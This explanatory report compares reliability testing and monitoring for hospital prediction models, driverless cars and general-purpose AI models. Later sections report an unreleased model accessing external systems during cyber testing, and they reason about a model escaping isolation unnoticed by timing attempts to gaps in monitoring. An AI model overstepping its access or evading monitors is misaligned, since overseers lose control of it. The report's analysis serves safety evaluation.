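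Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the first version at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. So even after local fine-tuning, a threshold from one hospital would not give the same reliability level at another.

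### When the pandemic changed the patients

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from its sepsis prediction model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model raised spurious alerts. Reweighting past cases cannot correct for this kind of change, because the same inputs now indicated a different risk of sepsis.

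According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the hospital acted on nurses' complaints three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, without waiting for outcome statistics. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts jumped across all the hospitals studied even though they had fewer patients. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, put the increase at 43%.

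Some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The 24-hospital study notes that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. The number of alerts was therefore a sign that something had changed, but it can't be used to work out how often the model was wrong. The study also notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward short of staff.

Finlayson and colleagues list many less dramatic causes of such shifts, including new software, a merger with a rural practice, and payment rules that encourage doctors to record more sepsis. It is hard to predict from such a list which changes will matter. One of their examples is the introduction of a more sensitive troponin test (a blood test for heart damage), but *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) detected no shift at two hospitals that made this change. It did detect shifts at another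 hospital when the numbers of two other blood tests changed.

### How far models decline in use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked four clinical models in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Staff used all four in routine care, and nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. The table compares each model's results before release with its results from the seventh month of use onwards.

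| What the model predicts | AUROC before release | AUROC in later use | Calibration slope before release | Calibration slope in later use | Delay until the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| A bad outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 7–30 days |

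The 95% confidence intervals extend up to 0.03 on either side of each AUROC and up to 0.07 on either side of each slope. The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are spread out correctly, with 1 being ideal. With a slope of 0.71, if the model gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the true odds differ only about fivefold. A model can still rank patients well after losing calibration, but a hospital that acts at a fixed predicted risk will then act on too many or too few patients.

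Kopanitsa concludes that calibration declined earlier and more consistently than AUROC. This is clearest for the first two models, whose AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months while their calibration slopes fell to 0.88 and 0.86. The scan model's AUROC, by contrast, had already fallen by 0.03 by then, and the confidence interval for its slope still included 1. A hospital that monitored only one of the two measures could have missed the decline in some of the models.

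The loss of calibration was more closely associated with changes in the flow of data than with changes in the patients. In the first two models, recent vital signs and laboratory results were missing more often when the model made its prediction. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, without waiting for outcomes. The study shows only an association, so missing data might have increased alongside some other change that caused the loss of calibration. All four models also come from one organisation.

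Some models lose little accuracy in real-time use. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* (2026) reports that AUROC fell by a statistically significant but modest amount and that performance remained high. The patients in that study differed from those used for training, so time alone may not explain the decline.

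### What recalibration can repair

To study the effects of maintaining a model, Davis and colleagues trained models on surgery at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then applied the models to about 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. Software tracked the calibration errors and, whenever they grew, chose the mildest correction that would help. It recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

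These corrections kept calibration steady across the whole population, but they restored accuracy in only one of the three models. Recalibration converts old scores into better probabilities but mostly leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it cannot recover information that the inputs no longer contain. When a gap between men and women or between Black and white patients had begun to change, an update sometimes closed it and sometimes widened it. The software monitored only the population as a whole, and women accounted for 9% of the operations.

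Two simulations tested full retraining of models for emergency departments, where staff soon know whether a patient was admitted. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), the AUROC of an unchanged model fell from 0.852 to 0.799 between 2019 and 2024, while weekly retraining held it at 0.838. Weekly retraining also reduced the average gap between predicted and observed admission rates from 5.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

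*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on data from the following six years. Retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months brought no further gain.

The unchanged model's AUROC was higher in the simulation than in training (0.875 against 0.860), but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. If a hospital had used the model to plan capacity, as the clinic does with its forecast, and the forecasts were too low, that error alone would have used up about seven beds of any safety margin.

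### Why violations go uncounted

All these repairs require confirmed outcomes, which hospitals often lack. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) names this scarcity as a main obstacle to monitoring, and reports that clinicians usually just check average model performance by hand occasionally.

Even when outcomes do arrive, they can come too late to prevent many decisions based on a faulty model. Kopanitsa's scan model made 68,000 predictions over the study, or roughly 3,000 a month. Outcomes can take up to 30 days to arrive, so the hospital may make another 3,000 predictions with a faulty model before it can check the first one. The intensive-care model's outcomes arrive after only one to three days, but it makes around 2,000 predictions a day, so it can also make thousands before the first one is checked.

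In validating the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour before a blood count was available, because the developer advises against using such early scores. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If the hospital counted those cases as missed, the share the model caught would fall from 60% to about 42%. The exclusion may be reasonable, since no model can warn of sepsis that has already begun, but a hospital that quotes the 60% needs to know which patients the figure covers.

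Treatment creates a harder problem, because a successful alert can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without early treatment. The model raises an alert for 300 patients, including 60 of those 100, and early treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 60. The hospital's records then show 70 patients who deteriorated, only 30 of whom had an alert. From these records, the model appears to have caught 43% of cases instead of 60%, and the patients with alerts appear to have had a 10% risk instead of the 20% they would have had without treatment.

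Recalibrating on these records would make matters worse. The updated model would give the same kind of patient a risk of 10%. If the hospital treats patients early only when their predicted risk is above 15%, it would stop treating these patients early, and their actual risk would return to 20%. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a model changes the data that later versions learn from.

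A model's measured accuracy can also partly reflect what doctors already know. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that Epic's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. They therefore repeated their evaluation of the second version using only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The first version seldom added to what doctors knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the 2021 study, only 183 (7%) were identified by the model and had not received antibiotics in time.

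Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently before release, with its scores hidden from clinicians, so that its alerts can't affect the outcomes. This works only once, because after release the hospital would have to withhold some alerts to get equally clean data, which is hard to justify if the alerts help. The four health systems also kept calculating the first version's scores in the background after switching to the second. This let them compare the two versions directly on the same patients, although treatment prompted by the second version could still have affected the outcomes.

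### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical models as medical devices. A developer normally needs new approval for a significant change, which discourages frequent recalibration. Under a predetermined change control plan, the developer describes future changes in the original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

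*PRIME 2.0* (2025), a checklist for AI in heart imaging, explains that the plan must describe each modification and the protocol for making it, including how the developer will retrain the model. In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA also asks for an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. Approval therefore covers a procedure for producing new versions as well as the version the FDA has examined. Similarly, the Belgian regulator approves Elia's sizing method, and Elia refits the model every month.

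The *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* paper says the FDA's guidelines emphasise continued evaluation in real-world use, including prospective, statistically valid monitoring. This emphasis leaves developers much more freedom than a fixed rule such as the 99% that EU law sets for electricity reserves. *PRIME 2.0* recommends setting the threshold that triggers an update in advance, looking for the cause of a decline before choosing a remedy, and repeating every pre-release test after each update.

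If the developer retests an updated model on the original cases, the result does not show how the new version handles current patients. Testing it on new cases raises the problems of delay and treatment again. The results of Davis and colleagues are also a reason for the protocol to test each group separately, since an update that passes on the whole population may still widen a gap between groups.

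The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), observe that medical models commonly advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. They consider this approach generally inconsistent with safety-critical engineering, where a developer should show before release that a system is safe without relying on human intervention. The nurses at Michigan showed that a human check has some value. But Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists who relied too much on a computer aid for mammograms became worse at finding disease themselves, so the check may weaken the longer a model is in use.

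### How many miles prove a fatality rate

Driverless cars have no practitioner to take responsibility for each decision, so the evidence must come from the system's own record. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much driving that would take. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule for records without violations, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse requires

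3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, long enough for nearly 100 deaths at the human rate.

Testing for less serious outcomes takes far fewer miles. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to support a claim that a driverless vehicle's injury rate is no higher than that. A developer can therefore learn about injuries quickly, but this reveals very little about deaths unless the two rates move together. They may not, because software could prevent most low-speed collisions and still fail in the rare high-speed situations that kill people.

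### What crash comparisons of driverless fleets have found

Driverless fleets have since covered enough miles for their injury rates to be compared with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Waymo, a driverless taxi service, using miles driven through the end of January 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from reports that the US road safety regulator requires, and compares Waymo's crash rates with human rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same areas.

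The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 96% below the human rate for those with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% below it for those in which an airbag opened (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, as were crashes with a suspected serious injury. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

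This is strong evidence about injuries. Even at the unfavourable end of the interval, the fleet's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was only 13% of the human rate. But Waymo's own researchers wrote the study, and the intervals cover only chance variation in the number of crashes, not errors in the human benchmark, which is uncertain because many drivers never report minor crashes.

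The same miles provide little evidence about deaths. At the national rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 5.3 per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate.

The calculation also assumes that crashes are independent. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software. If that software misjudges flooded roads, one storm could cause many crashes. A fleet may have a good record over many millions of miles without ever driving through such a storm, in which case the record does not reflect that danger.

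### Whether old miles count after an update

A software update changes the system that the developer has been collecting a record of. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives a new version every six weeks. Each version then drives 12 million miles, over which human drivers would cause about 0.13 deaths. If only the current version's miles count, no version will approach 275 million miles. With no deaths in 12 million miles, the developer could claim only that the version's death rate is below about 23 times the human rate.

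Injuries are easier to check for each version. Human drivers would cause about nine injuries in 12 million miles. If injuries are independent, a version with four or fewer over the same distance would show a lower rate than human drivers at 95% confidence.

The most cautious position is to start again from zero when a system changes, and established safety standards come close to it. The National Academies note that most of these standards require testing and renewed certification after a change, and expect that the rules will need to be extended for learned components. In medicine, *PRIME 2.0* similarly asks developers to repeat every pre-release test.

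Crash comparisons, by contrast, add up all the miles across software versions. Kusano and colleagues' total describes the fleet's history accurately, but applying it to the newest version assumes that updates have not made the software worse. That is plausible on average, since developers test updates and intend them as improvements, but software that is better on average can still have a new fault in one rare situation.

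A predetermined change control plan is a compromise in which old evidence still counts as long as the change stays within limits the regulator has accepted. The same approach could be used for miles driven. If the developer can show that an update makes fatal crashes at most 1.5 times as common, miles driven before the update can still support the claim that the fleet matches the human rate, but the fleet needs 412 million of them instead of 275 million. This applies the likelihood-ratio bound to software. The 1.5 is difficult to justify. Replaying recorded drives in simulation can provide some evidence, but a recording does not show how other drivers would have reacted to different behaviour.

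Confidence also falls with each update. Suppose the old miles give 95% confidence in the fatality rate, and the developer is 99% sure that each update does no harm. By the union bound, after ten updates the developer can be only about 85% confident in that rate, unless new miles add evidence. This calculation is rough because it treats the developer's judgement as a probability, but it shows why a long series of small, apparently safe updates deserves periodic reassessment.

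### A new city

When a fleet moves to a new city, the software may stay the same while the roads and weather change. The developer can reweight the old miles to match the new mix of streets, but only for conditions the fleet has already driven in. Suppose the fleet has never driven in snow, 5% of the miles in the new city are in snow, and the fatality rate is ten times as high in snow as in other conditions. The overall rate would rise by 45%, and the developer could not have predicted this from the old record.

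The National Academies point out that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, depends on using the system in conditions similar to those considered in its design. They also recommend that engineers list the situations a system can meet, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and verify its performance in each one instead of drawing test cases at random. A developer entering a new city could then see which situations lack evidence. Testing each situation also prevents good results in common situations from hiding failures in rare ones, which can happen when only overall reliability is measured.

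Showing 99% reliability at 95% confidence in each of 1,000 situations takes about 300,000 failure-free tests, and 99% is a low standard for a pedestrian crossing. The list of situations will also be incomplete, because new kinds of vehicle and obstacle keep appearing. The National Academies want each learned component to have a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but acknowledge that its measured accuracy will hold only if those used to measure it are representative of future ones, which nobody can test before release.

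### Feedback and fallbacks in the three domains

The table sets hospitals and driverless cars beside the electricity grid.

| | Electricity reserve | Clinical prediction | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay until the outcome is known | Minutes | One day to eight weeks in Kopanitsa's study | None for most crashes, but a death is expected only once in about 92 million miles at the human rate |
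| Volume | 35,040 quarter-hours a year | 68,000 to 1.24 million predictions per model in 18–24 months | 56.7 million miles by January 2025 |
| Independence of failures | Neighbouring quarter-hours resemble each other | The same patient receives many predictions, and a data fault affects many patients | Cars share software |
| Fallback | Fixed minimum reserve and slower power stations | Clinicians' own judgement | Slowing down or stopping |

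A large number of predictions provides less evidence than it seems to, because the same error can repeat. Kopanitsa's intensive-care model made 1.24 million predictions for 105,000 patients, or about 12 each, and if it misjudges a patient in the morning, it may well do so again in the afternoon. Errors can repeat in grid data too, but Elia uses the size of every imbalance to set its margin, whereas most patients without sepsis and most miles without a crash provide little information about how close a failure was.

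The grid's fixed minimum is also the most dependable of the three fallbacks. Hospitals can switch a model off and return to ordinary care, as Michigan did, if their staff have kept the necessary skills. How much they lose by doing so depends on how useful the model was. Michigan probably lost little by switching off a model that missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

A car can slow down when its prediction is uncertain, which gives its sensors more time and makes any collision less severe. The National Academies recommend this, along with a very large margin around any unfamiliar object that looks able to move. In effect, the car adjusts its margin to the current risk, as Elia does each day. But the car must first detect when its prediction is uncertain. If the system that checks for fog or unfamiliar objects is itself a learned model, it will make errors too, and the car may continue at full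 speed when it should slow down.

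## Experiments and pre-release tests: general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or coding agent, takes on whatever tasks its users bring, so the situations it will meet are harder to list than those of a driverless car, which does one job. Researchers have applied chance constraints when such a model gives an output and when a developer fine-tunes it (trains it further for a new task). Release decisions are much further from a chance constraint, because developers' published standards are mostly stated in words rather than numbers.

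### Choosing an output within an allowed violation probability

*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts a six-step filter between a model and its final output.

1. The model proposes several outputs, for example 16 replies to a prompt. The developer adds a default output that is known to be safe, such as a refusal.
2. A smaller model, the safety classifier, labels each proposal as safe or unsafe.
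3. The developer runs the classifier on a large set of cases with known labels, and counts how often it passes unsafe cases and how often it passes safe ones.
4. Bayes' rule combines these rates with a prior, which is the share of proposals the user expects to be unsafe. This gives the probability that a proposal is unsafe even though the classifier passed it.
5. The developer replaces that probability with a deliberately pessimistic upper bound.
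6. An optimiser picks the best proposal whose bound is within the allowed violation probability. If there is none, the system gives the default output.

The fifth step is necessary because the labelled cases also help to train the classifier, so its errors on them are likely to be too low. Kim and colleagues allow for this with a radius ξ (xi) around the classifier's raw score. An unsafe case counts as passed if any score within the radius would pass it. A safe case counts as passed only if every score within the radius would. The bound is

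u⁺ × q / (s⁻ × (1 − q) + u⁻ × q)

where q is the prior share of unsafe proposals and u⁺ is the share of unsafe cases that count as passed. The shares s⁻ and u⁻ are the safe and unsafe cases that pass at every score within the radius.

Suppose the clinic has a language model draft replies to patients, and 10% of the drafts are unsafe. Of 10,000 unsafe test drafts, the classifier passes 50, and another 50 are within the radius of passing. Of 10,000 safe drafts, it passes 9,000, including 8,500 that pass at every score within the radius. The plain estimate is that 0.06% of passed drafts are unsafe, but the pessimistic bound is 0.13%. If the clinic allows 0.1%, it cannot send any of these drafts. It has to shift the classifier's scores until the bound falls to 0.1%, which means refusing more patients.

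### Results on a robot, a language model and a factory

Kim and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, a simulated robot drives to a goal while avoiding hazards. An action is unsafe if the robot enters a hazard within the next 60 actions. Collecting 5 million safe and 5 million unsafe cases took 300 to 500 million simulated actions. With very strict limits, the robot had 3 collisions in 10 million actions. A standard method that limits the expected penalty for collisions had 1,000 to 3,000 at the same level of performance. Each collision can make up to 60 earlier actions unsafe, so 3 collisions correspond to at most 180 unsafe actions, or about 1 in 56,000.

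In a language experiment, researchers used about 689,000 labelled cases to filter replies from OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022. Their method added 18% to the computation needed for each reply. The share of harmful replies stayed below the allowed level, and the replies were more helpful than the unfiltered model's at the same level of safety. One simpler filter, trained in the standard way, did about as well.

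The last experiment concerned a factory that makes four products and should stop making any product for which demand is low. Hourly records of electricity use and weather in New York stood in for demand. The researchers trained the predictor on 2020, used 2021 and 2022 as labelled cases, and tested on 2023. Violations again stayed below the allowed level, and revenue was higher than with the other methods. This is the only one of the three experiments with a real gap in time between the labelled cases and the test, although electricity use and weather in one year probably resemble those of the year before.

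### Do the conditions of the guarantee hold?

Kim and colleagues prove that the bound is valid under two main conditions. First, the labelled cases must be close to the real inputs. Specifically, if each of the n cases is surrounded by a ball of some radius ζ, any k of these balls must together contain at least k/n of the real distribution. Second, the classifier must be smooth enough that inputs within ζ of each other have scores within ξ of each other.

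The radius is the weakest part. The researchers acknowledge that the ξ they used may be smaller than the theorem requires. To study the effect of more data in the robot experiment, they increased the number of cases from 10,000 to 10 million and made ξ a thousand times smaller. But the robot's observation consists of 60 numbers, and in 60 dimensions the bound in their own proof guarantees that a thousand times more data shortens the distance between cases by only about 6%. They also prove that the number of cases needed to keep classification errors below α is at most

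A × α^(−2d)

where d is the number of input dimensions and A is a constant. With 60 dimensions, halving α multiplies this number by 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶. Both figures are worst cases, and real inputs probably occupy a small part of the space. Still, the low violation rates are experimental results, and the theorem does not guarantee them.

With little data, the pessimistic bound was not enough even in practice. For the factory, the researchers calibrated the final system on a separate year of data, because they had too few cases to rule out overfitting with a reasonable ξ. Conformal methods require separate calibration data from the start.

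The prior also has to be right. If half of the clinic's drafts are unsafe instead of 10%, perhaps because people are trying to get dangerous advice, the bound rises from 0.13% to 1.2% with the same classifier. This error would not show up in the labelled cases, because the user supplies the prior. For the factory, Kim and colleagues calculated the prior from all four years of data, including the test year, which a real planner could not have done.

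In the language experiment, a larger model labeled the replies used for both calibration and the final test, so the result shows that the method limits the rate of replies which that model labels harmful. If 1% of the replies it labeled harmless were in fact harmful, a measured rate of 0.1% would mean a true rate of about 1.1%.

The optimiser in this experiment also had no criterion for choosing among the replies that passed. One that chose the most helpful reply might favour replies the classifier misjudges, and the selected risk could then exceed the bound. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attacks using unfamiliar inputs may threaten the guarantee, and suggest continuously updating the labelled cases and the prior. This would require labelling new cases faster than attackers find new methods.

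### Limiting how many answers get worse during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, sometimes even when the new data are harmless. Developers usually guard against this by limiting the average loss of safety over a set of test prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) points out that a good average can hide serious failures. Suppose a developer allows the log-probability of the desired safe answers to fall by 0.05 on average. If it falls by 0.4 for 10 answers out of 100 and stays the same for the rest, the average fall is 0.04 and the model passes.

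They instead require that the fall exceed a threshold for at most a share α of the prompts. In their main experiments, they set α to 5% and the threshold to 0.1, a fall that makes the answer about 10% less likely. The model in the example would fail, because the fall exceeds the threshold for 10% of its answers.

Training works by small adjustments, and a count that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no indication of which way to adjust. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp that is never below it. If Δ is the fall in log-probability, the ramp is

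max(1 + 10 × (Δ − 0.1), 0) = max(10Δ, 0)

Its average must be at most 5%, so the average fall must be at most 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. The enforced constraint therefore still limits an average, but it is strict because gains on easy prompts cannot offset losses on others. Unlike a pure chance constraint, it also limits severity. A model would fail if one answer in 100 fell by 1.0, even though only 1% of its answers would exceed the threshold.

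At each training step, the method checks whether the ordinary update would move the model too quickly towards breaking the constraint. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The guarantee assumes exact values of the constraint, but the method estimates them from small batches of prompts, and the researchers note that the resulting noise can lead to violations.

They first trained three models to answer safely, then fine-tuned each on three tasks, using 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. Another model judged the answers to 700 harmful prompts. The table shows the results for school mathematics, the hardest of the three tasks.

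| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint | Maths accuracy before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35% | 64% | 36% | 17% | 63% | 27% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55% | 68% | 55% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 89% | 79% | 18% | 36% | 27% |

The constraint kept the share of harmful answers almost at its starting level. When the researchers raised the harmful share of the fine-tuning data from 5% to 50% on a simpler task, the smallest model's share of harmful answers rose from 31% to 34% with the constraint, compared with a rise from 43% to 55% with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the safety examples and the test prompts came from the same collection throughout, so the experiment does not show how the model would respond to new kinds of harmful request.

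The constraint limits only how much a model deteriorates from its starting point, so the α of 5% is also not the share of unsafe answers. The starting points were poor, and the initial safety training had itself raised the share of harmful answers from 43% to 55% for the larger Qwen model and from 55% to 79% for Llama. The seven other defences in the comparison also differ in how they update the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the chance constraint.

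### The case for and against a probability threshold for release

A release decision has to account for many kinds of harm, including some that nobody has tested for. A developer could still set a risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly probability that the model contributes to a disaster of a given size. Developers more often use capability thresholds, where they choose an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and require extra safeguards before a model reaches it.

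The main argument for a numerical risk threshold is that it is needed to calculate how large a test or margin has to be. Setting the number before the tests also prevents a developer from deciding what counts as good enough after seeing the results. It would let outsiders compare developers and ask whether AI should meet the same standard as other dangerous technologies. Structural engineers can derive such a target by weighing the cost of making a structure safer against the cost of its failure.

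The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk well. That risk depends on who obtains the model, what they want and how well others defend themselves, and there is no record of comparable disasters to learn from. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. A developer under commercial pressure could also adjust uncertain estimates until they fell below the threshold.

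*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that risk thresholds can help to set capability thresholds, so the two approaches can work together. A developer might decide what yearly probability of a disaster is acceptable, then work out how capable a model could be before it exceeded that probability. This at least makes the assumptions visible, so other people can dispute them one by one. A direct limit on probability seems feasible now for failures that testers can count, such as an agent deleting files without permission.

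A capability threshold also needs a safety margin, because a test score only predicts what the model can do in the real world. If the real abilities of 19 earlier models were known, conformal ranking could use them to set that margin at 95% reliability. But the method assumes that the models are exchangeable, and each is usually more capable than the last, so the newest is likely to exceed a margin based on earlier ones.

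### What developers' standards say about probabilities

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, counts twelve policies for managing severe risks from such models in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It describes their aim as keeping risk at an "acceptable level". Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model at either level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because the framework attached no probabilities to any specific risk. The framework does set test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold,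 so it has limits, but it does not state an allowed probability of violating them.

A model can do damage before release, including during the tests meant to show that it is safe. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its controls and began rewriting its rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with new Californian and EU laws in mind, already applied risk assessment to some models that only its own staff use.

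OpenAI has also turned to safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have historically used them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026, which cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines propose thresholds that would block a model if it recognised tests too often, but The Indian Express reports no figures for them.

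OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases, among other processes, by 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. At each stage OpenAI asks whether several layers of protection, including isolation and monitoring, are together sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This standard is again stated in words. It can stop a release, as when OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. However, outsiders cannot tell how far that model fell short.

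A safety case could include probabilities. If a model tries to leave its isolated environment in one run in 1,000, the isolation fails one time in 100, and the monitor misses one attempt in ten, then one run in a million ends in an unnoticed escape. Multiplying these rates assumes that the three events are independent. A capable model might attempt an escape only when it has found a gap in both the isolation and the monitoring, and then every attempt would succeed unnoticed.

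On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit, and the first limit would focus on whether they can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Outsiders also cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published. The limits would be capability thresholds, so a safety margin set in perplexity would protect people only as far as perplexity tracks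 what a model can do.

### How much a clean test supports

Suppose a developer does set a limit, and an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure. If the runs are independent, the rule for records without violations supports a failure rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. But testers often write a limited number of scenarios and repeat each one many times. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios with 100 runs each, and runs in the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the usual formula for the effective number of runs gives

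3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

so the test supports a failure rate of about 1%, not 0.1%.

For example, suppose the agent never fails in most scenarios but fails 10% of the time in a few of them. A hundred runs of such a scenario would almost certainly include a failure, so 30 scenarios without a failure show with 95% confidence that at most 9.5% of all scenarios are of this kind. The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.95%. If failure rates varied more smoothly between scenarios, the same test would give an upper limit of about 0.4%, which is still four times as high as 0.1%.

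Repeating the same scenarios more often hardly helps. With 1,000 runs of each scenario, the developer would have 30,000 runs but only about 297 effective ones, and more repetition could never raise that number above 300. Running 3,000 scenarios once each would provide 3,000 independent runs, if the scenarios really are different. A test report therefore needs to give the number of scenarios as well as the number of runs.

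A reported failure rate also depends on what the testers asked. On the simpler task, Entesari and Fazlyab's smallest model gave harmful answers to 34% of 700 prompts, all of them requests for something harmful. If one prompt in 1,000 in ordinary use were of this kind, and the model answered all others safely, its overall rate of harmful answers would be 0.034%. Both rates would be correct, but a reader who knew only one could badly misjudge the model.

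### From one task to ten million

A model that completes ten million tasks a day with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per task would fail 100 times a day on average. Limiting it to one expected failure a year would require a failure rate of about 1 in 3.65 billion. Showing that the model meets this rate would take about 11 billion independent test runs with no failures.

The choice between these limits depends on who bears the harm. If a failure, such as a wrong date in a letter, affects only the person who set the task, limiting the per-task failure rate is reasonable because the benefits also grow with use. If a single failure could harm many people who never used the model, the developer should limit the total number of failures for the year. The allowed per-task rate then has to fall as use grows, so a model that met the limit at release could exceed it a year later without having changed.

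The chance of breaking a limit also grows with the length of the task. If each action of an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking a limit and the actions are independent, a task of 1,000 actions has about a 1% chance of breaking it at least once. A developer who tests short tasks and releases the agent for long ones would underestimate the failure rate per task, even if the rate per action stayed the same.

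Heavy use makes monitoring faster. The sequential test described earlier needs up to 83,000 trials on average to detect a sixfold rise from 1 in 100,000, and this model completes that many tasks in 12 minutes. But many language model failures, such as plausible but wrong answers, are hard to recognise.

### Users who look for failures

Some users deliberately search for prompts that make a model fail, much as an optimiser picks the options on which a learned limit is wrong. Suppose a model handles 10 million tasks a day and fails on 100 of the ordinary ones. If one task in 1,000 comes from a user trying to make it fail, and one in ten of those attempts succeeds, these users cause 1,000 failures a day, ten times as many as occur in ordinary use. A test on ordinary prompts would miss these failures.

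A low failure rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 95%. To reduce that probability to 5%, the developer would need a success rate of about 1 in 5,850 per attempt. Once one person finds a method that works and publishes it, others can use it immediately, and the attempts are no longer independent.

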